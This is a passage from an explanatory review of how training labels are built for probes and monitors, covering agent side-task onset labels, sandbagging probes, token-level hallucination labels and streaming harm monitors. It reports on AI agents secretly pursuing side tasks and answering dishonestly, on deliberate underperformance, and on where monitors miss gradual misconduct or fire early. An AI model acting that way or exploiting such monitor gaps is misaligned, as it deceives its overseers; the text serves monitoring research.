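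A language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, marks each step separately as side task, benign or undecidable. The first step marked as side task is the onset. That step and all later ones count as positive, while the earlier steps and all steps of honest runs count as negative. If the model marks steps 6 and 9 of a ten-step run as side task, steps 6 to 10 are positive, although steps 7, 8 and 10 may be ordinary.

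This labelling makes sense given the follow-up question. After step 6, "No" is a false reply to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", whatever the agent is doing by then. But the labels show only where the problem starts. A probe that first flags step 10 is still counted as correct on that step, even if the agent did the damage at step 6. And if the judge places the onset too early, every step from there up to the real onset gets the wrong label.

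The researchers trained the probes on FIBS, where each transcript has one label, and used the step labels only for testing. The probes transferred well. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agent's actions as text. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the EFC probe caught 73% of positive steps on both benchmarks, 25 to 28 percentage points more than the language model Kimi K3 caught from the transcripts.

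No design was best for every agent. With Kimi K3 as the agent on SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe caught 64.5% of positive steps and the linear probe 16.4%. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe caught 45.6% and the EFC probe 29.1%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same steps they used for testing. The false positive rate is per step, and honest BashArena runs by Qwen3.5-397B average 78 steps. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 54% of honest runs.

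The step labels depend on how much context the judge gets. In a sample of SHADE-Arena steps that deliberately included many doubtful cases, Haiku repeated its label 95% to 97% of the time when given the same request again. It kept 90% of its labels when it also saw the agent's reasoning, and 83% when it saw the whole run so far. Claude Opus 5.5 settled 40 disputed steps with the full run in view. For 9 steps it agreed with the original label, and for 22 it agreed with the label Haiku gave after seeing the reasoning. Such disputes are rare across all steps. After weighting by how often each kind of step occurs, the labels with and without the reasoning agree 97.3% of the time.

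A more serious limitation is that some wrongdoing can't be assigned to a single step. The researchers excluded one scenario because its side task concerned a proportion over the whole run, and eleven others because their steps were hard to label one at a time. In a scenario about allocating money to charities, the judge found an onset in only 4 of Kimi K3's 25 side-task runs, although the agent completed the side task in 24. The analysis leaves out runs without an onset, so failing to catch them doesn't lower the reported recall. A label on the whole run is probably better for gradual misconduct like this.

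### Choosing among the response tokens

A response label doesn't specify which tokens the probe should read, so without a follow-up question the developer has to choose them. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging over all the tokens did substantially worse than using the last one. The choice can also determine how a change in format affects a probe, as an experiment from September 2026 illustrates.

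The experiment followed up a puzzling finding that linear probes trained on role-playing dialogues ranked deceptive responses below honest ones when tested on sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on a test). The difference in format might have been responsible, since the dialogues were free-form and the sandbagging responses were structured answers to multiple-choice questions.

To test this, the researcher trained two probes for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the role-playing data. One used the average activation over the whole response, and the other used the average over the last four tokens. Both probes then scored two versions of each of 912 sandbagging responses, the original and a fixed one-sentence template that stated only the chosen answer. Both versions of a response had the same label.

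| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised one probe's AUROC and lowered the other's by almost as much. The difference between the two changes was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). On the original responses, one probe did slightly better than guessing, while the other ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Reporting only the label, the layer and the type of classifier would omit the choice that made these results differ.

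The experiment doesn't show which reading is better in general, or why the results differ. The main test used one small model, and in an earlier trial with a model from another family, the template barely changed the AUROC for whole-response averaging. Each reading had its own probe, so both the training and the tokens differed between readings. The data came from earlier studies, and a question's source dataset alone predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.946. Most importantly, the template removed the reasoning that the sandbagging labels were based on. A response reduced to a single answer kept the label "deceptive", even though the remaining sentence may not have been deceptive.

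## Labelling invented names, dates and citations in long answers

One label for a whole answer, such as the botanist's biography, can't show which details are false. Nearly all the answers may also get the same label, in which case a probe can't learn much from the labels. The data for *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) includes answers of up to 1,024 tokens to LongFact, a collection of prompts that ask for many facts. GPT-5 mini judged 872 of 956 training answers by Llama-3.1-8B to be hallucinated, meaning that they contained false or made-up information, but only 35 of 981 by Llama-3.3-70B. The second count may be too low, because GPT-5 mini relied on its own knowledge.

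Obeso and colleagues label entities, which are mostly names, dates, numbers and citations. They give every token in a false entity the label 1 and train the probe to score tokens while the model is still generating the answer.

### Entities or claims

The more common approach is to check claims. Methods such as SAFE and FActScore use a language model to rewrite an answer as short, self-contained statements, then look for evidence on each one. Suppose an answer about a botanist contains the sentence "He studied in Leiden and published his first flora there in 1851." One extracted claim might be "Jan Visser published a book on plants in Leiden in 1851." If this claim is false, it is unclear which tokens in the original sentence should get the label 1, because the claim uses different words. By contrast, the annotator copies the entity "1851" exactly as it appears in the answer, so a program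 can find its tokens.

Entities also suit streaming, because a probe can score a date as soon as the model has written it, whereas extracting a claim requires a finished sentence. Checking claims also takes a lot of computation. Obeso and colleagues note that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each requiring several searches and model calls.

The idea of labelling entities comes from *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with 18,785 annotated entities. Marking and checking that many entities one by one is laborious, so the team started from claims and mapped them back to entities in the text.

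Claims can therefore be matched to their place in the text, but this takes extra work. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to extract the claims from a finished answer and assign each one to a run of tokens. It then feeds each claim into a language model, applies a probe to the activations, and gives the probe's score to the assigned tokens. If two claims share a token, like "He" in the sentence about the botanist, the token gets the score of the claim found first. Probes trained on LongFact answers had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 on claims from biographies. The method needs far less computation than sampling many answers, but it can't flag a claim while the model is still writing.

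### From a prompt to token labels

Obeso and colleagues produced their labels in four steps:

1. **Prompts.** They used the 2,280 LongFact prompts and wrote a set about ten times as large, LongFact++. It has 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 prompts about landmark US court cases. Models often refused to discuss less famous cases, and refusals contain little to label.
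2. **Answers.** Each model wrote answers of up to 2,048 tokens. An added instruction asked for as many specific names, numbers, places and dates as possible.
3. **Checks.** Claude 4 Sonnet copied each entity word for word, searched the web for evidence, and chose "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To count as supported, an entity had to be correct in its context as well as real.
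4. **Mapping.** A program searched the answer for each copied entity and discarded any it couldn't match. This also removed entities that Claude had made up itself. Each token of a matched entity got the entity's label, and all other tokens got a 0.

Both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" count as hallucinated. A positive label therefore means the annotator didn't find adequate support, so a true but obscure detail can get a positive label.

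This choice can affect many labels. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) labelled about 5 million entities in answers to the same kind of prompts. They found 22.9% unsupported and labelled another 11.6% "insufficient information". Under Obeso and colleagues' rule, a third of the positive labels would therefore mark details that nobody had found to be false. That share may be somewhat high, because Prasad and colleagues checked every entity twice and also chose "insufficient information" when the two checks disagreed. In the original data, a human annotator agreed with 84% of a small sample of labels.

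Half of the labelled spans have at most five tokens, and about a tenth have more than 13. Even a short span can include words that are not wrong, which is why the training loss has two parts.

### The loss, term by term

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a linear probe, it is

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

CE is the cross-entropy introduced earlier, pᵢ is the probe's score for token i, and yᵢ is that token's label. The first sum covers all tokens in the answer. The second covers the labelled spans and compares each span's label yₛ with the highest token score in that span. The number ω sets the relative weight of the two sums.

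The weight wᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled entity and 1 for all others. In the botanist's biography, 36 of the 300 tokens belong to checkable details. With equal weights, these tokens would account for 12% of the total weight in the first sum, but with wᵢ they account for 58%. The low weight on other tokens also means that when the annotator misses an error, the probe gets only a small penalty for giving it a high score.

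The second calculation covers spans longer than the error, as in the earlier example of "born in 2002", where only "02" is wrong. Suppose the probe sensibly scores "born" and "in" at 0.1 each, "20" at 0.2 and "02" at 0.9. The table shows the loss for this span and, for comparison, the loss if the date had been correct.

| Part of the loss | Date is false (label 1) | Date is correct (label 0) |
|---|---|---|
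| Token by token, with weight 10 | 63.2 | 27.4 |
| Highest score in the span | 0.11 | 2.30 |

If the date is false, the token-by-token part is large because "born", "in" and "20" have low scores. Training on the token-by-token part alone would push the probe to treat harmless words as signs of an error. The span-maximum part is almost zero, because it needs only one high score in the span. If the date is correct, the same high score is a mistake, and the span-maximum part is large until every token in the span has a low score.

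The span-maximum part adjusts the probe only through the highest-scoring token of each span, which may be any token in the span early in training, when the probe is still untrained. Obeso and colleagues therefore start with ω = 0, so that every token contributes, and gradually raise it to 1.

When ω reaches 1, the first sum disappears, so the final stage of training doesn't penalize high scores on text between the entities. The probe may well still give that text low scores because of its earlier training, but this isn't guaranteed, which matters for a monitor that raises an alarm when any token has a high score.

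The span-maximum rule also applies in testing, where an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. This means nobody needs to know in advance which token will reveal the error. In "born in 2002" it is probably the last one, but it can also be the first. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) cites a finding by Snel and Oh that the model's uncertainty over its next token identified the first token of a hallucinated span fairly well, with an AUC near 0.8, but was nearly useless for the tokens after it. The disadvantage of the rule is that one stray high score is enough to flag a correct entity, and long entities are more likely to contain one.

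### Detection results

Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on about 25,000 answers, including some short answers to trivia questions. One is an ordinary linear probe. The other adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights inside the language model, so it changes the activations as well as reading them.

The comparison method was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. In long answers, the text was cut just before an entity, the model continued it ten times, and the continuations were grouped by meaning. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets.

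| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

Both probes did much better than semantic entropy on long answers. A likely reason is that a long answer can continue correctly in many ways. After "Her books include", a model may name a different real title each time, so the meaning varies even though each title is correct.

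Asking the model directly also worked poorly on long answers. When Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence back to the model and asked whether it contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia. Follow-up questions worked much better for deception, but a model that has invented a date may have no belief about the right one.

A monitor with 72% recall still misses many errors. The answers that Prasad and colleagues labelled contained an average of 42 supported and 15 unsupported entities. At the LongFact error rates, a monitor would flag about 11 of the 15 unsupported entities and 4 of the 42 supported ones. Those flags could be useful to an editor who checks each one, but the monitor is not accurate enough to certify the rest of the text.

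The HealthBench result is encouraging because the training data contained no HealthBench questions. But, as in the high-stakes study, the same annotator labelled the training and test data, so the probe may have learned that annotator's habits. Probes can also transfer poorly to other kinds of data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict the quality of whole responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, a simple probe for long responses by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.32 on data like its training data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data. When a language model judged the test responses, the scores on other data were slightly better, at 0.08 to 0.14. These probes learned from one value per response, so the results may not apply to probes trained on entity labels.

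The MATH result is more surprising, because the solutions contain no labelled entities and the probes were not trained on mathematics. Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score in each solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The probes seem to detect a broader sign that the model is likely to be mistaken. But the test doesn't show that the highest score falls on the faulty step.

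Adapters improve detection but also change what the model writes, and the setting used for the main results does little to prevent this. For Llama-3.1-8B, another model preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's in only 34% of comparisons, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty on changes to the model's next-token probabilities removed nearly all of these losses. The adapted model then won 53% of comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU, while its AUROC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. The linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, had an AUROC of 0.854. Anyone who uses adapters should therefore include this penalty, as Obeso and colleagues recommend.

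### Withholding an answer

A monitor that scores tokens during generation can stop an answer before the user sees a false detail. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped generating and gave a reply such as "I don't know".

Llama-3.3-70B alone attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. For 1,000 questions, these rates imply the following:

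| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The system avoided 83% of the wrong answers but lost 55% of the correct ones. This might be acceptable where a wrong answer is very harmful, but Obeso and colleagues consider it impractical where users also expect help. Half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Weak models benefited less. For Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 5.5% to 11.3%, and the system lost about 70% of the correct answers.

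The same rule would be worse for long answers. With dozens of entities and a 10% false positive rate per entity, almost every answer would contain at least one false alarm. A system for long answers needs to act on each flagged entity, for example by underlining it or asking the model to reconsider it.

Prasad and colleagues built a system of the second kind for Gemma-3-12B. When a probe flags an entity, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, correct or retract it. They trained the model to do this by using other probes to reward good corrections and retractions. With the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of the reduction, 35 percentage points, came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The answers contained 59 checkable entities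 on average, compared with 64 before, so the reduction did not come mainly from leaving entities out.

### Later probes on the same material

Two later studies report higher AUROCs than Obeso and colleagues, but neither is a direct comparison.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the released LongFact labels to train a linear probe and a small neural network probe for Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, the network's AUROC was 0.953 and the linear probe's was 0.902, but their recall at a 10% false positive rate was almost the same, at 70% for the network and 69% for the linear probe.

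For the same model, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.838 for a linear probe and 0.895 with adapters. The gap doesn't prove that the newer probes are better, because Liang and Wang evaluate single tokens and Obeso and colleagues evaluate whole entities. Liang and Wang's figures also show signs of a problem. AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places for every probe on every dataset, although the two metrics measure different things. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is under the model, does worse than guessing on all four datasets, whereas Obeso and colleagues found it clearly informative for both of their main models.

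Other evidence also suggests that the choice of classifier matters little. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on three models and four other datasets. The difference in AUROC was at most 0.01 in all 12 comparisons.

Liang and Wang's loss includes a span term that weights high-scoring tokens more heavily instead of using only the highest-scoring one. Removing the term lowered AUROC by only 0.013, but it lowered recall at a 10% false positive rate by 17 percentage points. If this result holds up, span terms matter most at the strict thresholds that a monitor would use.

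Prasad and colleagues used the LongFact++ prompts but generated new answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label them. Their probe combines the activations from all of an entity's tokens into one score, so it needs no span-maximum rule. Its AUROC was 0.94 on entities that the annotator had already marked. Obeso and colleagues had reached 0.84 on LongFact++ with a linear probe and 0.89 with adapters, both for Gemma-2-9B, a smaller and older model. The improvement could come from the probe design, the much larger number of labels, the double checking or the newer model.

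In use, the system also has to find the entities, so Prasad and colleagues trained a separate probe to do this. With both probes running during generation, 85% of the flagged entities were hallucinated, and the system caught 56% of all hallucinations. That recall is lower than the 72%, but the false positive rate was probably lower too. If the answers contained the same mix of entities as the training data, the system flagged only about 3% of the entities that were not hallucinated. The later work therefore seems to be an improvement, but the system still can't replace checking because it misses 44% of hallucinations.

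### What entity labels miss

Some false statements contain no false entity. If an answer says that Visser taught Blume when in fact Blume taught Visser, both names are correct but the relation between them is wrong. Claude's instructions cover part of this problem by requiring an entity to be correct in its context, so a real medal that the botanist never won should get a 1. In the teacher and student example, however, there is no obvious reason to mark one name rather than the other.

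Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". This catches errors outside a strict definition of an entity, but it makes the labels less precise, because they don't show whether the academy, the year or the election itself is wrong.

Labelling other parts of the sentence is a more systematic solution. *HalluEntity* also labels predicates, so a word like "taught" can be marked as false. *Enoki* (2026) uses this dataset to test a method that checks fact-like units and tracks where each one appears in the answer. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.776 for GPT-5.2 prompted to mark hallucinated text. This suggests a system can combine the advantages of claims and entities, but the best version relies on a 120-billion-parameter language model, so it needs much more compute than a probe.

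Entity labels also can't show where reasoning goes wrong. A solution can use only correct numbers from the question and still divide where it should multiply. The MATH result suggests that probes trained on entities can still pick up some of these errors. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) used several language models to mark the faulty parts of worked solutions, and took a weighted combination of their judgements as the token labels. This works for any text, including text without names or dates.

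Entity labels based on web searches are also unsuitable for checking whether an answer agrees with a source. Suppose a company report gives the firm's founding year as 2003, but it was founded in 2002. In a summary of the report, these labels would mark 2002 as correct, although it contradicts the report, and 2003 as wrong, although it matches. RAGTruth, the dataset Itkin uses, instead has labels for text that contradicts the supplied source or goes beyond it. A developer monitoring summaries needs labels of this kind, even if the errors are again mostly names and dates.

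## Labelling the tokens that make a text harmful or false

A program can find the tokens of names and dates in an answer because they have clear boundaries, which harmful passages usually lack. Instructions for breaking into someone's email account may consist of words like "guess", "password" and "reset", which are all harmless by themselves. Anyone labelling the tokens of such a text first has to decide whether a label of 1 marks the offending words, every token from where the harm begins, or the one word that makes a statement false.

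One prompt in FineHarm, a dataset with token labels for harm, asks a model to sort four numbers, write a poem about the ocean, explain how to hack into a private email account and suggest a healthy breakfast. Suppose a model does all four in that order, with a disclaimer before the hacking steps. The first two kinds of label would then look like this:

| Part of the answer | Offending words | Everything from the onset on |
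|---|---|---|
| Sorted numbers, poem and disclaimer | 0 | 0 |
| Hacking steps | 1 on some words, 0 on the rest | 1 |
| Breakfast recipe | 0 | 1 |

The third kind of label doesn't apply, because no single word makes the instructions harmful. The choice between the other two depends on what the monitor does. If it cuts out the harmful part and keeps the rest, the 1s on the recipe are errors. If it stops the answer at the first sign of harm, the user never sees the recipe, so its labels hardly matter. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Kelp* to justify training a monitor whose scores stay high once a response has become harmful.

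### FineHarm and the streaming content monitor

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built the FineHarm dataset by marking the harmful words in responses. They started with about 43,600 prompt-response pairs, some from an existing dataset and some with responses from an uncensored model, and first tried two other labelling methods. In one, they marked tokens to which a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it gave very different probabilities. In the other, GPT-4o-mini deleted as few words as possible to make a response harmless, and they labelled the deleted words harmful. They rejected both methods because the labels seemed unreasonable when they read them.

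They noticed, however, that harmful intent shows more in nouns, verbs and adjectives than in words like "of" and "and". This led to a simpler method:

1. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels every sentence as harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers keep harmful responses with at least one harmful sentence, and harmless responses with none.
3. A program marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. All other words get a 0, and each token takes the label of its word.

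The resulting dataset has about 29,000 pairs, of which 12,837 contain a harmful response. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, the labels mark 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words, or about 136 of the 416 words in an average response.

A word's part of speech is a crude indicator of harm. One of the dataset's hateful responses contains the sentence "They are the problem." The rule can mark "problem" but not "They", although the sentence is hateful only because of who "they" are. The sentence labels may also be too broad, because the language model was asked for "harmful or sensitive" sentences. The second step seems to have removed about 45% of the harmless responses, compared with 9% of the harmful ones. If so, FineHarm lacks many of the harmless responses on sensitive topics that are most needed for training a monitor.

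Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) also criticises the labels. Manual inspection found substantial noise in them, and the report argues that it is difficult to give a single token a stable label because harm often depends on how words combine. The objection is sound, although the report introduces a competing benchmark.

Li, Sheng and colleagues compared the three labelling methods by training a monitor on each. They scored the monitors by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The part-of-speech labels gave 0.979, compared with 0.928 for deletion and 0.899 for the probability comparison. But these figures measure verdicts on whole responses, so they don't establish that the labels mark the right words. The comparison also didn't include a monitor trained with every word in a harmful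 sentence marked, which would have shown whether the part-of-speech rule adds anything.

The streaming content monitor trained on these labels is a separate language model, not a probe on a frozen one. It comes in three sizes based on Qwen2.5, and training changes all of its weights. Its results therefore don't show how much a probe could learn from the same labels. During training it has two classifiers, one that scores every token and one that uses the last token to score the whole response. The loss has three parts:

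L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_response + β L_logic

The first two are the usual cross-entropy on the token labels and the response label. The third is

L_logic = −log(1 − r + r·m)

where r is the response score and m is the highest token score. If r is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, the loss is 1.27, and it falls to 0.05 when m rises to 0.95. If r is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.11 whatever m is. So this part pushes the monitor to flag at least one token in a response that it scores as harmful, but does little to prevent flags in harmless responses. The token labels have to do that.

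After training, the developer removes the response classifier and uses only the token scores. The monitor stops a response once k tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have scored above a threshold. As k rose, precision increased from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The main results use k = 4. Because the count never resets, long responses have more chances to reach k. If 0.5% of harmless tokens crossed the threshold, a harmless 1,000-token answer would contain five false flags on average, more than the four needed to stop it.

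The table compares the monitor's macro F1 with that of ordinary classifiers trained on whole responses.

| Model size | Whole-response classifier, complete text | Same classifier, applied after every token | Streaming content monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.956 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.982 | 0.878 | 0.979 |
| 7 billion | 0.928 | 0.786 | 0.975 |

A classifier that has only learned from complete responses does poorly on unfinished ones. The largest such classifier wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless responses, compared with 2% for the monitor of the same size. So token labels, together with the new loss, clearly helped on this data. The monitor may do less well on other data. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 for harmful responses of 0.60 to 0.83 for the monitor's largest version on three other collections, compared with 0.97 on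 FineHarm.

The monitor also stopped harmful responses early, after 18% of their tokens on average and within the first 10% for about half of them. But stopping early is only good if the harm has started or is certain to follow. Li, Sheng and colleagues report that the monitor responds to words like "However" when they come between a disclaimer and harmful instructions. That may be a useful warning, but "However" can also introduce safety advice.

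Human annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens in 300 responses, and Fang and colleagues compared the first marked token with the point at which each monitor fired. The streaming content monitor and a rival, Qwen3Guard-Stream, both tended to fire before the first marked token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on keywords. The comparison supports their own method, which needs no token labels, and it uses only responses in which the harmful part is easy to find. It still suggests that part of the 18% figure comes from firing too soon.

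### Finding the onset

Onset labels for tokens follow the same rule as the step labels for agents. The annotator has to find only one boundary, but finding it is still hard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that annotators agree poorly about single tokens, and so marks only the first unsafe sentence in its test data.

For the training data, Qwen3Guard's developers used language models to find the onset, the exact token where a response becomes harmful. Several models continue a response from each token, and the token is a candidate if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial. This test alone would place some onsets too early, because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Another model therefore checks whether the text up to the candidate is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. The first token that passes both tests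 is labelled as the onset.

In almost 86% of 813 responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell within the sentence that annotators had marked. A flag can fall in the right sentence and still come before the first explicitly harmful token, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding by Fang and colleagues. The 86% figure excludes responses on which the annotators disagreed. If many of the responses were harmful from their first sentence, a monitor could score well just by flagging immediately.

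### The prompt shortcut in HaloGuard 2.0

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, show that this last possibility is a real problem. HaloGuard 2.0 is a small language model fine-tuned to score each token of another model's response. Its first training set has 478,532 responses, 144,721 of them unsafe. To find the onset of the unsafe content, a language model quoted the first passage that makes the response unsafe, and a program located the quotation in the text. Training ignored responses on which two such models disagreed.

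The loss also gives extra weight to tokens near the onset, to teach the guard when to fire as well as whether to fire. In the first training phase, the onset token and the 16 tokens on each side of it count five times as much as the others. For a 300-token response with its onset at token 200, this raises those 33 tokens' share of the total weight from 11% to 38%.

But only 3,122 of the unsafe responses, or 2.2%, have any safe text before the harm. In the rest, every token is labelled 1, so the token labels add no information to a single label for the whole response. A guard can then do well in training by predicting from the prompt whether the response will be harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes the same pattern in existing safety datasets, where most unsafe responses turn harmful near the start. FineHarm's harmful words are spread fairly evenly over the responses, but that doesn't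 rule out the problem, because a response that is harmful throughout also has an even spread.

Lenin and colleagues tested for the shortcut with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The guard from the first training phase fired on the harmful response alone in only 13.9% of pairs. It fired on both in 45.8% and on neither in 40.4%. On the harmful responses, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began.

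Lenin and colleagues also cite the guard never firing on the safe response alone. That is weaker evidence, because a perfect guard would never do so either. The early alarms are more convincing, as is a result from an intermediate version of the guard. At the first response token, when this version had processed little except the prompt, its score averaged 0.59 on safe responses that it later flagged and 0.24 on those it didn't.

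To correct this, the researchers made a second training set of 106,043 responses. About half of its unsafe responses begin with safe text, such as a caveat or a refusal. A model generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the onset is known exactly. Every safe response also has an unsafe counterpart to the same prompt. Two earlier attempts show why the details of this pairing matter:

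- The researchers first relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe.
- They then used pairs in which different models had written the safe and unsafe responses. Accuracy on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points on a 100-point scale. The guard may have learned to recognise the writing style of each model.

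The final guard averages the weights of the original guard and a copy trained on the second dataset. Its average F1 on the six benchmarks is 83.6, up from 72.8, and it produces 38% fewer false positives. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same benchmarks to choose the alarm thresholds and to find the errors that guided the second dataset's design. In an earlier round, averaging also made the guard miss more harmful passages that began partway through a response. An equal average caught 47.6% of them and had an F1 of 81.0, while the copy on its own caught 72.6% and had an F1 of 76.3. A developer who mainly wants to stop harm midway may therefore prefer the copy, despite its lower F1.

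Before labelling a dataset, it is worth checking what share of its harmful responses begin with safe text. If the share is close to zero, labelling exactly where the harm starts adds almost nothing, and collecting more responses of the same kind won't help.

### The word that makes a statement false

For false statements, the label can be narrower than an onset or even an entity. In 2025, a researcher tried to train a probe that fires only on the word that makes a statement false, to help a monitor ask follow-up questions about suspicious passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For example, both answers to the question about the capital of France begin "Located on the Seine River", but one ends in "Paris" and the other in "London".

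Claude 3.5 Haiku then marked the false tokens in about 150 of the incorrect answers. Every token in the correct answers was labelled 0. The researcher discarded about 10% of the answers Claude had marked up because it had left out tokens, and about 30% because it had marked nothing as false, although every answer contained an error. That left about 100 labelled pairs. The linear probe was a logistic regression on activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

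On new answers of the same kind, the probe usually gave the false word a high score and other tokens low scores. It failed on some examples, including two about Warsaw and Sofia. Probes trained on the average activation or the last token gave much more diffuse token scores. Giving every token the label of its whole answer worked badly, which makes sense because "Located on the Seine River" is equally true in both answers.

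The token-trained probe also did better than the mean probe at judging whole statements, even though it was trained on only 114 labelled statements and the mean probe on more than 600. This may be because token labels give the probe many training examples per statement instead of one, and direct it to the part that matters.

This result is encouraging but weak evidence. The data was split into training and test sets differently for the two probes, so the token-trained probe may have had easier test examples. The researcher also used the test data to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and picked the displayed examples somewhat selectively. The comparison didn't include stronger designs, such as probes that learn how to weight tokens. Discarding the answers in which Claude had found nothing false may have removed the harder cases. The probe worked only partly in a quick test on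 statements that weren't answers to questions.

The question-and-answer format also removes ambiguity about which token is wrong. "London is the capital of France" becomes true if "London" changes to "Paris" or if "France" changes to "England". If the sentence answers a question about the capital of France, only the city can be the error. Without a rule for such cases, annotators of ordinary text would label identical errors differently.

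### The hindsight problem

An annotator who reads a finished text can mark a word as false because of what comes after it. In "The human heart has two chambers", the false word is "two", because the heart has four chambers. But after "two" the sentence could still continue with "atria" and be true, so the number isn't recognisably false until "chambers" appears.

With causal attention, the activation at "two" is the same in both sentences, as long as everything before it is the same. Suppose the training data contains ten such sentences, seven with "chambers" and three with "atria". The probe then gets the same activation with the label 1 seven times and the label 0 three times. Its total loss at this token is

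−7 log p − 3 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag "two" in all ten sentences, including the three true ones. Neither a better classifier nor more data of the same kind can fix this, because the information that separates the two cases isn't there yet.

The problem is less severe when the monitored model writes the text itself, because its activation at "two" can help predict the next word. In the 2025 experiment, Claude had written the answers and Qwen only processed them, so Qwen's activations couldn't reflect a plan to write something false. Labels on the model's own responses would be a better test.

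Another solution is to label the token where the error becomes recognisable, in this case "chambers". The activation there can contain the information the probe needs, but the probe then flags the wrong word, and only after the user has seen "two". For a finished text, a probe could instead combine the activation at "two" with those of later tokens. It could then flag "two" itself, but it would no longer score tokens as the model writes them.

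Harmful text raises the same difficulty over longer stretches. In an example from Lenin and colleagues, an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. The final check in Qwen3Guard's labelling reduces the problem because the judging model sees only the text up to the candidate token. *SingProbe Technical Report* applies the same idea to sentences in building its test data. A language model labels the first sentence, then the first two together, and so on until it labels the text unsafe.

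That method still involves some hindsight, because it places the onset at the start of the sentence that made the text unsafe. The sentence's opening words count as unsafe even if the harm appears only at the end. HaloGuard 2.0 has the same problem within the harmful passage, because its labels begin at the passage's first character and the loss gives extra weight to the tokens around that point. A developer could exclude the first few tokens after the onset from the loss, but Lenin and colleagues chose not to, so their guard learns to flag words that may look no different from the start of a safe answer.

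## What labels cost and how often they are wrong

The cost of labelling a dataset is the number of texts times the judgements per text times the price per judgement, plus the cost of an audit. In an audit, people relabel a sample to find out how often the labels are wrong. A prompt label needs one judgement, while token labels can need dozens per text, and each judgement may require a web search.

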